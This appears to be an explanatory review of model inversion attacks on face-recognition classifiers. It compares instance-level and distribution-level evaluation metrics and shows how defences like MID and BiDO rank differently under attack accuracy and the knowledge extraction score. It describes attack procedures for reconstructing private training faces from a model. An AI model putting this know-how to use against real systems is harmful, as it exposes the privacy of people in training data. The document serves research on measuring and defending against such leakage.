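# Instance-level and distribution-level evaluation of model inversion attacks, and why the two can disagree

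## What a model inversion attack recovers and the two ways to score it

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine-learning model to work out what its training data looked like. The earliest one, from 2014, targeted a linear regression that personalised drug doses. Someone with access to the regression could infer genetic markers of the patients in its training data. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, extended the attack to deep neural networks that classify images. Much of the research since then has attacked face recognition models, which can leak people's faces.

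*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) gives the example of a high-security building that admits its staff by face recognition. The operator trains a classifier, called the target model, on photographs of the staff, with one class per employee. For each new picture, the classifier outputs a probability for every class. Suppose an attacker gets a copy of it through a data breach or a dishonest cloud provider. The attacker can then run as many images through it as they like, read its parameters and compute gradients, which show how to change an image to raise a chosen output. Researchers call this white-box access. The attacker also has public photographs of faces collected from the internet.

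The attacker doesn't have the staff photographs or names and doesn't know what these people look like. Class 17 is just the seventeenth number in the output. The public photographs don't show these people either, because experimenters make sure that nobody appears in both the public and private sets. The attacker can learn how faces look in general from the public set, but has to get anything specific to class 17 from the target model. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) compares the attacker to a "phantom sketch artist", with the model as the witness.

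Some attacks need less access to the model. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), lists attacks that need only the output probabilities and others that need only the predicted class. These attacks search differently, but researchers can score their results in the same ways.

### How the attack works

The obvious approach is to adjust the pixels of an arbitrary image until the target model assigns it to class 17 with high confidence. This produces blurry faces on shallow networks, but on deep ones it produces meaningless patterns that are still classified as class 17 with high confidence.

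To fix this, Zhang and colleagues restricted the search to realistic images. They trained a generative adversarial network on the public faces. Such a network consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers (a latent code) into an image, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Once the generator is good enough, most latent codes produce a plausible face. The attacker then uses the generator as a generative prior, searching over latent codes instead of pixels.

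*Plug & Play Attacks* introduced the version that many later studies use. With the settings from *Be Careful What You Smooth For* for FaceScrub, a dataset of 530 celebrities, it runs like this for each class:

1. Sample 2,000 latent codes, generate a face from each and pass the faces through the target model. Keep the 200 codes whose faces already get the highest probability for the chosen class.
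2. Compute how each code should change to raise that probability, change it a little, and repeat for 50 steps.
3. Crop and flip each finished face at random 100 times, average the target model's confidence over the altered copies, and keep the 50 faces with the highest average.

The last step is included because a face that scores well at only one exact crop is more likely to be a fluke of the optimisation. Zhang and colleagues' original procedure was simpler. It ran 1,500 optimisation steps from each of five random starting codes and kept the result with the lowest loss on the target model. The selected images are the attack's reconstructions.

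Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the optimisation that most current attacks share as

min over w of [ −log P_T(y | G(w)) + λ L_prior(w) ]

Here w is the latent code, G is the generator, and G(w) is the image it makes from that code. T is the target model, y is the class under attack, and P_T(y | G(w)) is the target model's probability for class y given the generated image. The negative logarithm of this probability, usually called the identity loss, is zero when the probability is one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. L_prior(w) is a penalty for unrealistic images. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, it is the discriminator's realism score with the sign reversed. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the identity loss.

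Individual attacks depart from this template. *Plug & Play Attacks* drops the discriminator, which would keep the images too close to the public faces, and relies on the generator alone for realism. It also replaces the logarithmic loss with the Poincaré distance, because the gradient of the logarithmic loss approaches zero as the target model becomes confident, and the face then stops changing.

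The objective doesn't include any private photographs. The attacker raises the target model's confidence and hopes that this also produces a resemblance, but it may not. Struppek and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that a classifier only has to learn some combination of features that sets class 17 apart from the other classes, and it may never have encoded the rest of that person's face. Only someone who holds the private photographs can check the result, and they first have to decide what to check for.

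### Three things an attack might recover

The most modest goal of an attack is to recover a class's general appearance. Struppek and colleagues define an ideal attack as one whose reconstruction has the human-recognisable features characteristic of the class, such as hair colour, wrinkles or the distance between the pupils. Background and clothing don't matter. An image can reveal who someone is even if the training set contained no photograph like it.

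An attack might also try to recover how images vary within a class. For example, the target model gives the same label to photographs of an employee smiling, in profile, and with and without a beard. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, argue that inverting this many-to-one mapping should give a distribution of images for each person instead of a single portrait. Such an attack aims to recover P(X | c), the probability distribution of images X given the class c.

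The attacker might instead want one particular training photograph. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, think this goal deserves much more attention than it gets. In their medical example, the classes are diseases, so a typical image of a class shows what the disease looks like, which is public knowledge and harms nobody's privacy. Recovering one patient's scan can harm that patient's privacy. With faces, a person's general appearance is already sensitive, and individual photographs also reveal hairstyles, accessories and expressions.

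Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. A clearly recognisable portrait may not match any training photograph. A close copy of one training photograph reveals the person's appearance, but little about how they look in their other training photographs.

Papers on model inversion use "instance level" and "distribution level" in different ways. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era (2026)*, a survey, uses "instance level", "class level" and "distribution level" for what an attack tries to recover. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, applies "distribution level" to every score it computes, because each one summarises the whole reconstructed set. Here, the terms describe how a score is calculated. An instance-level measure judges reconstructions one at a time and then reports the share that succeed, or an average. A distribution-level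 measure describes the reconstructed set as a whole and is not defined for a single image. The usual instance-level measures check only whether each image shows the right person, not whether the attack recovered an individual training photograph.

### Attack accuracy

Before *The Secret Revealer*, researchers judged reconstructions mostly by looking at them. Zhang and colleagues wanted something that would scale, and they trained a second classifier, the evaluation classifier, to do the looking. It learns from the same private photographs as the target model and has the same classes. For N reconstructions,

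attack accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[E(x_i) = y_i]

where the sum runs over i from 1 to N, x_i is the i-th reconstruction, y_i is the class that the attack was aiming at, and E(x_i) is the class to which the evaluation classifier E assigns the image. The bracket 1[…] equals one if the statement inside is true and zero if it is false. With 530 people and 50 reconstructions of each, N is 26,500, and an attack accuracy of 50% would mean that E put 13,250 of those images in the intended class. Many papers add a looser version, which counts a success whenever the intended class is among E's five most probable.

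E has to be a different network from the target model. The attack optimises the reconstruction to raise the target model's confidence, so high confidence from that model doesn't show that the reconstruction resembles the person. It could be a meaningless pattern that exploits that network's quirks. E also has to be good at recognising the real people because, as Chen and colleagues put it, it is a proxy for a human observer. A second network trained on the same data for the same task may not be independent enough of the target model. This can lead to false positives, which are reconstructions that count as successes without showing the targeted person.

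### The knowledge extraction score

The other way of scoring starts from the reconstructions. Struppek and colleagues proposed it in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, in a comparison of defences that it did not always rank as attack accuracy did. They take all the reconstructions, label each with the class that the attack was aiming at, and train a fresh classifier on them. This surrogate classifier, S, learns the staff from the reconstructions alone. They then test it on the target model's real training photographs:

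knowledge extraction score = (1/M) Σ 1[S(x) = y]

where the sum runs over the M private photographs x, and y is the class of the person each one really shows. Random guessing among 530 people would score about 0.2%. If the surrogate classifier does far better than that, the reconstructions must carry information that separates the real people from one another. A variant tests S on the target model's test data, photographs of the same people that the target model did not learn from.

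The two formulas look almost the same, but attack accuracy uses a classifier trained on real photographs and tested on reconstructions, while the knowledge extraction score swaps the training and test images.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose an attack returns fifty copies of one frontal portrait for each employee, and E classifies every copy correctly. Attack accuracy is 100%, but a surrogate classifier trained on those copies will probably misclassify the profile shots among the private photographs, because its training data shows each person in only one pose and one lighting condition. Now suppose instead that half of the images for each employee are junk and the other half are excellent and varied. Attack accuracy drops to around 50%, but the surrogate classifier may still do quite well, since training often works despite a fair amount of junk.

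The surrogate classifier can use any regularity in the reconstructions that also holds in the real photographs, even one that wouldn't help a person recognise anyone. A high knowledge extraction score is therefore stronger evidence that information about the classes leaked than that a stranger could pick the employee out of a crowd.

### Feature distance and Fréchet inception distance

Two further measures turn up beside these. Feature distance works image by image, like attack accuracy, but reports how close each reconstruction comes to a real photograph instead of a yes or no:

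feature distance = (1/N) Σ min ‖φ(x_i) − φ(x)‖

The minimum runs over the private photographs x of the targeted class y_i, φ(x) is the list of numbers a neural network uses internally to represent the image x, and ‖…‖ is the straight-line distance between two such lists. The network is usually either the evaluation classifier or FaceNet, a separate model that predicts how similar two faces look. A lower distance is better for the attacker. The distance is not computed on raw pixels because a recovered face that is shifted or rotated would score badly, even though it identifies the person just as well.

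"Feature distance" here means the distance to the closest photograph of the person, as it does in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*. Zhang and colleagues used the term for the distance to the average of the class's photographs, and called the distance to the closest one "K-nearest neighbor distance". *Privacy Leakage on DNNs (2024)*, another survey, keeps their usage and notes that K, the number of neighbours, is usually 1. A bland average face can score well under their definition of feature distance, whereas a reconstruction scores well under the one used here if it is near any one real photograph of the person.

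Fréchet inception distance, or FID, is a distribution-level measure that researchers borrowed from work on image generators. An off-the-shelf image classifier (Inception-v3) turns every private photograph and every reconstruction into a list of features. The features of each set then get a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together, and

FID = ‖μ_rec − μ_priv‖² + Tr( Σ_rec + Σ_priv − 2(Σ_rec Σ_priv)^½ )

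where "rec" marks the reconstructed set, "priv" marks the private one, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The value is zero when the means and covariances agree, and lower means more alike. Labels play no part in it when researchers compute it over all classes together. If an attack delivered Alice's face under Bob's number and Bob's under Alice's, FID would not change at all, while attack accuracy would fall. Zhou and colleagues accordingly describe FID as a comparison of feature distributions and not a measure of target recovery. Both FID and the knowledge extraction score look at the set as a whole, then, but only the knowledge extraction score depends on who is who.

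### What hangs on the choice

A defence against model inversion changes how the operator trains or runs the target model so that it leaks less information. This usually lowers recognition accuracy or requires more computation or extra public data. Operators have reason to accept these drawbacks only if the leakage really falls, and they rely on one of these scores to judge whether it has. New attacks are also judged by whether they score better than older ones.

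Most reported scores are instance-level. Ho and colleagues find that nearly all recent work uses attack accuracy as its main measure. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy (2026)*, a study of defences, relies on attack accuracy, distance in FaceNet's representation and the evaluation classifier's average confidence. Qiu and colleagues test twelve attacks and seven defences under a common procedure with nine measures, none of which involves training a classifier on the reconstructions. A defence that blocked recognisable portraits but let class information through in some other form could score very well in such an evaluation.

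All of these scores also depend on the attack that produced the images. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, treat measured leakage as a lower bound, because a low reconstruction rate may mean that the model is private or only that this attack failed on it. This assumes that the successes are real. If the evaluation classifier accepts images that don't show the targeted person, attack accuracy can overstate how many recognisable faces the attack recovered, even if a better attack would have recovered more.

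## The 2021 attack that recovers a distribution of faces for each person

Zhang and colleagues posted their attack in late 2019 and published it in 2020. It returned one face per person, the best of five attempts. In the theoretical part of the paper, they wrote that the best outcome for an attacker would be to recover the whole distribution of the sensitive features for a class. They added that random restarts could turn the attack's single answer into an estimate of that distribution. But their experiments scored only the single faces.

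The private set was 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. For the evaluation classifier, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a strong face recogniser on a large collection of other celebrity photographs, then fine-tuned it on the 1,000 private people, whom it recognised with 96% accuracy. Under this classifier, an older attack that adjusts pixels directly had an accuracy of about zero, although the target models had assigned the patterns it produced to the intended class. Realistic faces generated without using the target model also scored zero, so realism alone wasn't enough. The new attack scored 28%, 44% and 46% on three target models.

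### Soft labels and a fitted spread

Chen and colleagues, who posted their paper in October 2020 and published it in 2021, saw two weaknesses in the earlier attack. The target model played only a small part in training the generator, helping to keep the generated faces distinct from one another. The attack also searched for a single image of each person, although the private data contained many.

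To fix the first, they ran every public photograph through the target model and kept the full list of output probabilities, called a soft label. A stranger's photograph might get 30% for class 17 and 20% for class 204, which indicates whose features the target model detects in it. The discriminator then had K + 1 outputs, one for each of the target model's K classes and one for "generated". Besides telling real images from generated ones, it had to reproduce the soft labels, by minimising

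L_soft = −E[ Σ T_k(x) log P_D(k | x) ]

Here E averages over public photographs x, the sum runs over the K classes, T_k(x) is the target model's probability for class k, and P_D(k | x) is the discriminator's probability for the same class. The generator learned to match the discriminator's internal features on real photographs, and those features now reflected what the target model responds to. Another term trained the generator to produce images that the target model classifies confidently.

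An experiment on handwritten digits shows the effect. The target model was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, and the public images showed only 5 to 9. When the 2020 attack tried to reconstruct a 0, it tended to produce a 6, which the target model classified as a 0 with high confidence. The evaluation classifier was trained on all ten digits and did not classify the 6 as a 0. By its measure, the 2020 attack had an accuracy of 8%, against 68% for the 2021 attack. With faces, however, the evaluation classifier has the same classes as the target model, so it has to assign every reconstruction to one of those people, even a face that belongs to nobody in the private set.

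For the second weakness, Chen and colleagues replaced the single latent code with a normal distribution of codes for each class. It has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the attack fits both:

min over μ, σ of E[ −log D(G(w)) − 100 log P_T(y | G(w)) ], with w = μ + σε

The average now runs over random draws of ε from a standard normal distribution, and D(G(w)) is the discriminator's probability that the generated image is real. The search starts at μ = 0 and σ = 1, which covers the generator's full range of faces, and runs for 1,500 steps. After that, each new draw of ε gives another face of the same person with almost no extra computation. The paper's examples vary in pose, expression, hair and beard.

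### A distribution scored one face at a time

The evaluation changed much less than the attack. Chen and colleagues drew five faces per person from the fitted distribution, ran the 2020 attack five times per person, and averaged the scores of the five images in each case. They described this as evaluating the recovery of "a representative input". Their results on CelebA, again with 1,000 private people, were:

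| Target model | Attack accuracy, 2020 attack | Attack accuracy, 2021 attack | Nearest-neighbour distance, 2020 → 2021 | FID of accepted images, 2020 → 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 21% | 72% | 1,773 → 1,380 | 52.5 → 23.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 32% | 81% | 1,673 → 1,325 | 50.1 → 26.4 |
| face.evoLVe | 31% | 81% | 1,704 → 1,358 | 33.8 → 25.3 |

The 2020 attack does worse here than in its own paper, probably in large part because Chen and colleagues averaged five attempts, while Zhang and colleagues kept the best one. The evaluation classifier came from the same published face-recognition system as the face.evoLVe target, so it gave a less independent evaluation of attacks on that model. But the 2021 attack's gains on the other two targets are just as large.

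The average attack accuracy doesn't measure whether the five faces differ from one another. Neither does the nearest-neighbour distance (feature distance, in the sense used here), because all five reconstructions may lie close to the same private photograph. Li and colleagues later made this objection to both measures. The paper's main numbers support the claim that a typical draw from the distribution shows the right person, at least as judged by the evaluation classifier. The evidence that the attack had recovered a *distribution* was mostly the printed examples.

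### FID without the failures

FID was the only score that evaluated the set as a whole, and Chen and colleagues computed it only on reconstructions that the evaluation classifier had assigned to the intended person. They had noticed that these images tended to have a lower FID than the rest, so FID and attack accuracy partly measured the same thing. They excluded the failures so that FID would complement accuracy by measuring how much further detail an attack leaks once it has recovered the person.

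The filtered FID describes only a selected subset of each attack's images. On VGG16, the filter removed 28% of the 2021 attack's images and 79% of the 2020 attack's. An attack that produces superb faces for 100 people and junk for the other 900 could have a better filtered FID than one that produces decent faces for all 1,000. The filter also makes FID depend on the evaluation classifier's mistakes, because it keeps false positives and removes good likenesses that the classifier missed. FID also tends to be higher on smaller samples, which works against the attack with fewer successes, so one can't tell from the filtered numbers alone which attack the filter favoured.

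The filter became a convention in later papers. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) kept it to follow the baseline, and *Trap-MID* (2024) kept it for consistency with earlier studies. *Trap-MID* proposes a defence, and when a defence is tested, the filter discards the images that the defence spoiled. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) extended the filter to the nearest-neighbour distance, again to make the score independent of attack accuracy.

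Qiu and colleagues later reran both attacks on FaceScrub and computed FID on all the images. The 2021 attack still had the better FID, 61 against 92, so at least in that test its lead didn't depend on the filter. Their results also suggest that FID and attack accuracy are less closely related across attacks than within one. The most accurate attack in the same comparison reached 99.8% but had an FID of 74, worse than the 2021 attack's. Failed reconstructions can hardly explain that difference, since there were almost none at that accuracy.

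Even with the filter, Chen and colleagues' two ideas ranked differently on the two scores. They added each idea separately to the 2020 attack, with VGG16 as the target. Soft labels alone raised attack accuracy from 21% to 35% and cut FID from 52.5 to 33.8. The fitted distribution alone raised accuracy to 47% but cut FID only to 45.3. The change meant to recover variety therefore improved the image-by-image score more than the score for the set. A plausible reason is that the attack has to find a region of latent codes where the target model's confidence stays high, which rules out isolated codes that succeed by chance. That helps accuracy even if the region is narrow.

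### Measuring variety within each person

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, argued that in theory the region shouldn't be wide at all. Chen and colleagues' objective is an average of losses, one for each face drawn. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so the best possible solution puts every draw on the single best code, with σ = 0. The distribution collapses to a point. Wang and colleagues added a term that prevents this:

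min over q of E[ −log P_T(y | G(w)) ] + γ KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) )

Here q is the distribution of latent codes fitted for the class, p is the standard normal distribution that the generator was built for, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. If q is normal, the divergence contains a −log σ term for each coordinate, which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. If the weight γ is zero, the collapse returns, and if it is very large, the attack produces generic faces unrelated to the target.

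The 2021 paper sought varied images of each person because a security system might check a sequence of images for realistic variation, and an impostor with only one portrait would fail. FID computed over all classes together can fail to capture variety within a class, so the paper added four scores, computed separately for each person in the features of the Inception network. Each score starts by drawing a ball around an image, just large enough to reach one of its nearest neighbours in the same set.

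- **Precision** is the share of reconstructions that fall inside the ball of some private photograph.
- **Density** counts how many such balls each reconstruction falls into, scaled so that it can exceed one.
- **Recall** is the share of private photographs that fall inside the ball of some reconstruction.
- **Coverage** is the share of private photographs whose own ball contains a reconstruction.

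Precision and density reflect realism, and recall and coverage reflect diversity. Recall is known to be vulnerable to outliers, because a reconstruction far from all the others gets a very large ball, which may contain many private photographs by accident. Coverage avoids this by drawing the balls around the private photographs instead, but it is less sensitive.

Some of their results on CelebA are below. DCGAN is an older image generator, and StyleGAN is a more capable one. A flow is a neural network that can represent distributions more complicated than a normal distribution.

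| Attack | Attack accuracy | Recall | Coverage | FID, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack | 7% | 0.21 | 0.83 | 43.2 |
| DCGAN, normal, γ = 0 | 24% | 0.03 | 0.79 | 29.0 |
| StyleGAN, normal, γ = 0 | 57% | 0.22 | 0.98 | 16.7 |
| StyleGAN, normal, γ = 0.1 | 23% | 0.42 | 0.98 | 13.5 |
| StyleGAN, flow, γ = 0 | 58% | 0.11 | 0.96 | 17.3 |

The two StyleGAN attacks with γ = 0 have nearly the same attack accuracy and FID, but one has twice the recall of the other. Raising γ to 0.1 nearly doubled recall but cut accuracy by more than half, and that setting had the best FID of all.

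Wang and colleagues didn't run the 2021 attack. The closest attack in their table is the DCGAN attack with a normal distribution and γ = 0, which lacks the soft labels. Its accuracy was more than triple that of the 2020 attack, while recall fell from 0.21 to 0.03, roughly as expected from the collapse argument. With StyleGAN, the collapse was far from complete.

The pattern was stronger on a more accurate target model built on the ArcFace face recogniser. There the flow attack reached 90% accuracy with a recall of 0.04, while the normal distribution reached 52% with a recall of 0.23. On chest X-rays, where the classes were diseases, the flow attack had higher accuracy (69% against 54%) but much lower coverage (0.12 against 0.43). The coverage gap is well outside its margin of error, but the accuracy gap means little because its margins of error are above 20 points and the evaluation classifier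 was right on only half of the real X-rays.

These diversity scores aren't enough on their own. The 2020 attack had a coverage of 0.83 even though only 7% of its faces showed the right person. Inception was trained to classify everyday objects, and its features can apparently place a stranger's face close enough to a person's photographs to count if the pose and lighting are similar. In Qiu and colleagues' rerun, recall was 0.055 for the 2021 attack and 0.797 for the 2020 attack, but coverage was about 0.02 for both, so outliers probably explain much of the 2020 attack's recall. The rerun is also weak evidence about variety because it had only five reconstructions per person.

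### One particular photograph

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *SecretGen*, objected to the goal of recovering a distribution. Their attacker has a copy of each private photograph with the face masked out and wants the missing part. The 2021 attack can generate any number of faces for class 17, but it can't be used to identify which one belongs behind a given mask. Even a perfect copy of P(X | c) wouldn't help with that. They instead compared their method with the 2020 attack, which can take a masked photograph as an extra input.

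They also scored the results at both levels, using attack accuracy as their "instance-level" protocol. Their "distribution-level" protocol was essentially the variant of the knowledge extraction score that uses test photographs, a year before Struppek and colleagues proposed it.

The two protocols could disagree. With VGG16 as the target and a mask over all the identifying features, the 2020 attack scored 30.5% on the instance-level protocol and 92.8% on the distribution-level one. SecretGen scored 31.2% and 79.3%. The 2020 attack used the known identity of the person in each photograph, while SecretGen had to predict it in this test. Yuan and colleagues explain that a wrong prediction pulls the face towards the wrong person. The classifier then learns from that face under the wrong label.

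They took the high distribution-level scores as a sign that reconstructions can be useful for training even when many of them fail individually. Much of that usefulness came from pixels the attacker already had. The attack completed masked copies of all the private photographs, including the ones later used for testing, so backgrounds and hair carried over. With a smaller mask, a baseline that filled in faces without using the target model scored 21.6% on the instance-level protocol and 75.9% on the distribution-level one. SecretGen, with access only to VGG16's output probabilities, scored 35.1% and 91.5%. Access to the target model therefore added about 14 points to the instance-level score and 16 to the distribution-level score.

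## Two defences ranked differently by identity matches and by classifier training

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, much of the reconstructions' value for training came from pixels that the attacker already had. Struppek and colleagues avoided this problem in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, the paper that introduced the knowledge extraction score. Their attacker starts with no private pixels, only the target model and a generator trained on public faces. The paper is mainly about label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers, but it also tests two earlier defences against model inversion, MID and BiDO. These two defences are ranked differently by the knowledge extraction score and by attack accuracy.

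### The experiment

The private photographs show the 530 people in FaceScrub or 1,000 people from CelebA. The target models are ResNet-152 networks. The Plug & Play attack uses a StyleGAN2 generator trained on a separate public collection of faces and returns 50 reconstructions per person.

The evaluation classifier is an Inception-v3 network that correctly classifies 96.2% of held-out real photographs on FaceScrub and 93.3% on CelebA. The surrogate classifier is a ResNet-50. Struppek and colleagues start their networks from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, unless they state otherwise, so the surrogate probably does too. These weights help a network detect edges, textures and shapes, but the surrogate has to learn from the reconstructions which face belongs to which class.

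The training and attack settings, including the random seeds, are the same for every target model. Each model undergoes only one attack because the attacks take so long.

### How MID and BiDO work

Both defences add a term to the loss that the operator minimises when training the target model. The ordinary loss, L_CE, only rewards correct classification. MID also penalises the model for revealing anything else about the photograph:

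L_MID = L_CE + β I(X, Ŷ)

X is the photograph, Ŷ is the model's output, and I(X, Ŷ) is their mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the photograph. β sets the strength of the defence. The output has to reveal who is in the photograph, but not the pose or lighting.

Mutual information is too hard to compute directly for a deep network. As Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *CALoR*, explain, MID approximates it with a layer of random noise. For each photograph, the network computes a mean μ and a spread σ for every feature in this layer, draws a random value from the corresponding normal distribution, and passes on only the random value. The penalty for each feature is

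½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the feature is pure noise and carries no information about the photograph. Any departure from those values increases the penalty, so the network should keep only the information it needs for classification. Struppek and colleagues put a noise layer with 1,024 features just before the target model's final layer.

BiDO, short for bilateral dependency optimization, acts on the layers in between:

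L_BiDO = L_CE + λ_x Σ d(X, Z_j) − λ_y Σ d(Z_j, Y)

Z_j is the output of the j-th of several intermediate layers, and Y is the correct label. d measures the statistical dependence between two quantities, such as pixels and intermediate features. It is large when photographs that are similar in one also tend to be similar in the other. The first added term penalises features that depend on the raw photograph, and the second rewards features that depend on the label. Struppek and colleagues kept λ_x at 0.05 and varied the defence by raising λ_y from 0.5 to 1.0 and then 2.5.

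Label smoothing is not a defence in its usual, positive form. It changes the answer that the model has to learn. Instead of 100% for the right person and 0% for everyone else, the target becomes

y_smooth = (1 − α) y + α / C

where y is the usual label, C is the number of classes and α is the smoothing factor. With α = 0.1 and 530 people, the right person gets about 90%, and the other 529 share the rest equally. This often improves accuracy on new photographs. Struppek and colleagues found that it also helps the attacker. They explain that it pulls photographs of the same person closer together in the model's internal representation and pushes different people further apart, which gives the attack better guidance. (They also tried a negative factor, which works as a defence.)

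### What the scores show

These are the main results. Test accuracy is the target model's accuracy on new photographs. The feature distance uses FaceNet, and a higher distance means less resemblance.

| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Feature distance | Knowledge extraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Undefended | 94.9% | 94.3% | 0.71 | 61.2% |
| FaceScrub | Positive smoothing | 97.4% | 95.2% | 0.63 | 71.0% |
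| FaceScrub | MID | 91.1% | 92.0% | 0.72 | 73.0% |
| FaceScrub | BiDO | 87.1% | 45.4% | 0.91 | 59.3% |
| CelebA | Undefended | 87.1% | 81.8% | 0.74 | 59.8% |
| CelebA | Positive smoothing | 95.1% | 92.9% | 0.61 | 66.1% |
| CelebA | MID | 80.4% | 78.0% | 0.74 | 70.9% |
| CelebA | BiDO | 79.9% | 63.7% | 0.81 | 60.6% |

On FaceScrub, BiDO cuts attack accuracy by 49 points but the knowledge extraction score by only 2. It also cuts test accuracy by 8 points. An operator might accept that loss based on attack accuracy, because the attack now produces less than half as many recognisable faces, but would see almost no benefit in the knowledge extraction score. On CelebA, BiDO cuts attack accuracy by 18 points, and the knowledge extraction score rises slightly.

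MID is a weak defence by attack accuracy, which it lowers by 2 to 4 points, and it hardly changes feature distance. By the knowledge extraction score, it is worse than no defence, raising the score by about 12 points on FaceScrub and 11 on CelebA. On both datasets, MID has the highest score of the four models, above even positive smoothing.

Both scores rank MID as leaking more than BiDO, but they differ on whether these defences leak less than an undefended model. On CelebA, from most to least leakage, attack accuracy gives positive smoothing, undefended, MID, BiDO. The knowledge extraction score gives MID, positive smoothing, BiDO, undefended.

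The surrogates' success doesn't depend on matching particular training photographs. On other photographs of the same people, which the target model was not trained on, the surrogates score 58.7% for the undefended FaceScrub model, 71.2% for MID and 55.9% for BiDO. This is the same order as on the training photographs, and the order also holds on CelebA.

### Stronger and weaker versions of the defences

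The main table uses the strongest BiDO setting for FaceScrub and the weakest for CelebA. The full set of BiDO results is more informative:

| Data | λ_y | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Knowledge extraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | No defence | 94.9% | 94.3% | 61.2% |
| FaceScrub | 0.5 | 93.7% | 89.3% | 70.6% |
| FaceScrub | 1.0 | 93.1% | 85.6% | 67.4% |
| FaceScrub | 2.5 | 87.1% | 45.4% | 59.3% |
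| CelebA | No defence | 87.1% | 81.8% | 59.8% |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 79.9% | 63.7% | 60.6% |
| CelebA | 1.0 | 75.8% | 43.3% | 56.4% |
| CelebA | 2.5 | 58.6% | 8.1% | 41.4% |

Both scores fall as BiDO gets stronger, but by very different amounts. In the last row, the evaluation classifier accepts only about 4 of the 50 faces per person, yet a surrogate trained on all 50 recognises 41% of the private photographs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The knowledge extraction score exceeds attack accuracy by more here than anywhere else in the study, though few operators would want this setting because the target model loses much of its own accuracy.

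For MID, the knowledge extraction score stays between 70% and 74% on FaceScrub and between 71% and 75% on CelebA at all three strengths. The rise over the undefended model therefore doesn't depend on one particular choice of β.

Struppek and colleagues tested MID and BiDO only on ResNet-152 in these high-resolution experiments, but they also report results for positive smoothing on two other architectures. ResNeXt-50 gives the same pattern as ResNet-152. With DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub, smoothing lowers the knowledge extraction score from 73.0% to 67.4% and attack accuracy from 96.1% to 94.9%, but the reconstructions still move closer to the private photographs as measured by feature distance. The effect on FaceScrub therefore depends on the architecture, and feature distance and attack accuracy can disagree even though both evaluate images individually.

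### How much could be noise

With one attack per target model, the main table gives no direct estimate of how much the knowledge extraction score varies by chance. But a later experiment in the same paper attacks a FaceScrub ResNet-152 trained without smoothing in what looks like the same way, with 200 optimised candidates and 50 selected by the model itself. Attack accuracy is almost unchanged, at 94.6% instead of 94.3%. The knowledge extraction score is 67.7% instead of 61.2%. (The paper prints the same 67.7% for a second selection of images, so one of the two may be a copying slip. A third selection scored 68.9%.)

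A difference of six or seven points is larger than any effect of BiDO in the main table. If the true value for the undefended FaceScrub model is nearer 68%, the strongest BiDO lowers the knowledge extraction score by about 8 points instead of 2, and both this score and attack accuracy show some protection. These data therefore don't show that BiDO leaves the leakage unchanged. The more robust finding is that attack accuracy falls by 49 points while the knowledge extraction score falls by somewhere between 2 and 10.

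MID's rise on FaceScrub also shrinks, from 12 points to about 5. Its rise on CelebA is 11 to 16 points, depending on β, which is harder to attribute to chance.

In the CelebA experiments, FID is 40 for the weakest MID setting but 94 and 97 for the two stronger ones, and it is 91 and 92 for the weaker BiDO settings but 46 for the strongest. The defences are unlikely to have caused this pattern. The images in some of these runs may have been processed differently, for example with another crop, and both CelebA defences in the main table come from the high-FID runs. MID's result still holds, because its weakest setting has a normal FID and the highest knowledge extraction score of all, 75.4%. The extreme BiDO result, 8.1% against 41.4%, also comes from a run with a normal FID.

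### Why the two scores might differ

Struppek and colleagues don't explain why MID and BiDO look so different on the two scores. Some of their other experiments are relevant, but the explanations below are hypotheses.

One possible explanation is that attack accuracy is close to its ceiling. When the evaluation classifier already accepts 94% of the reconstructions, better ones can hardly raise the score, while a surrogate at 61% accuracy can still improve a lot. This fits the results for positive smoothing well. On FaceScrub, smoothing adds 1 point to attack accuracy and 10 to the knowledge extraction score. On CelebA, where attack accuracy starts at 82%, it adds 11 points to attack accuracy and 6 to knowledge extraction. With only ten training photographs per person on FaceScrub, attack accuracy starts at 43%, and smoothing adds 18 and 8 points respectively. But the ceiling can't explain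 the results for BiDO, which lowers attack accuracy far below it. It also doesn't explain why MID lowers one score and raises the other.

A surrogate may also learn well from a set that contains many failures. If the failed faces for class 17 are wrong in different ways, their errors partly cancel out, and the surrogate learns what the remaining faces have in common. One supporting experiment used three different models to select starting faces for an attack, then optimised all the selected faces on the same undefended FaceScrub model. Attack accuracy ranged from 70% to 86% depending on the selecting model, but the knowledge extraction score ranged only from 78% to 80%.

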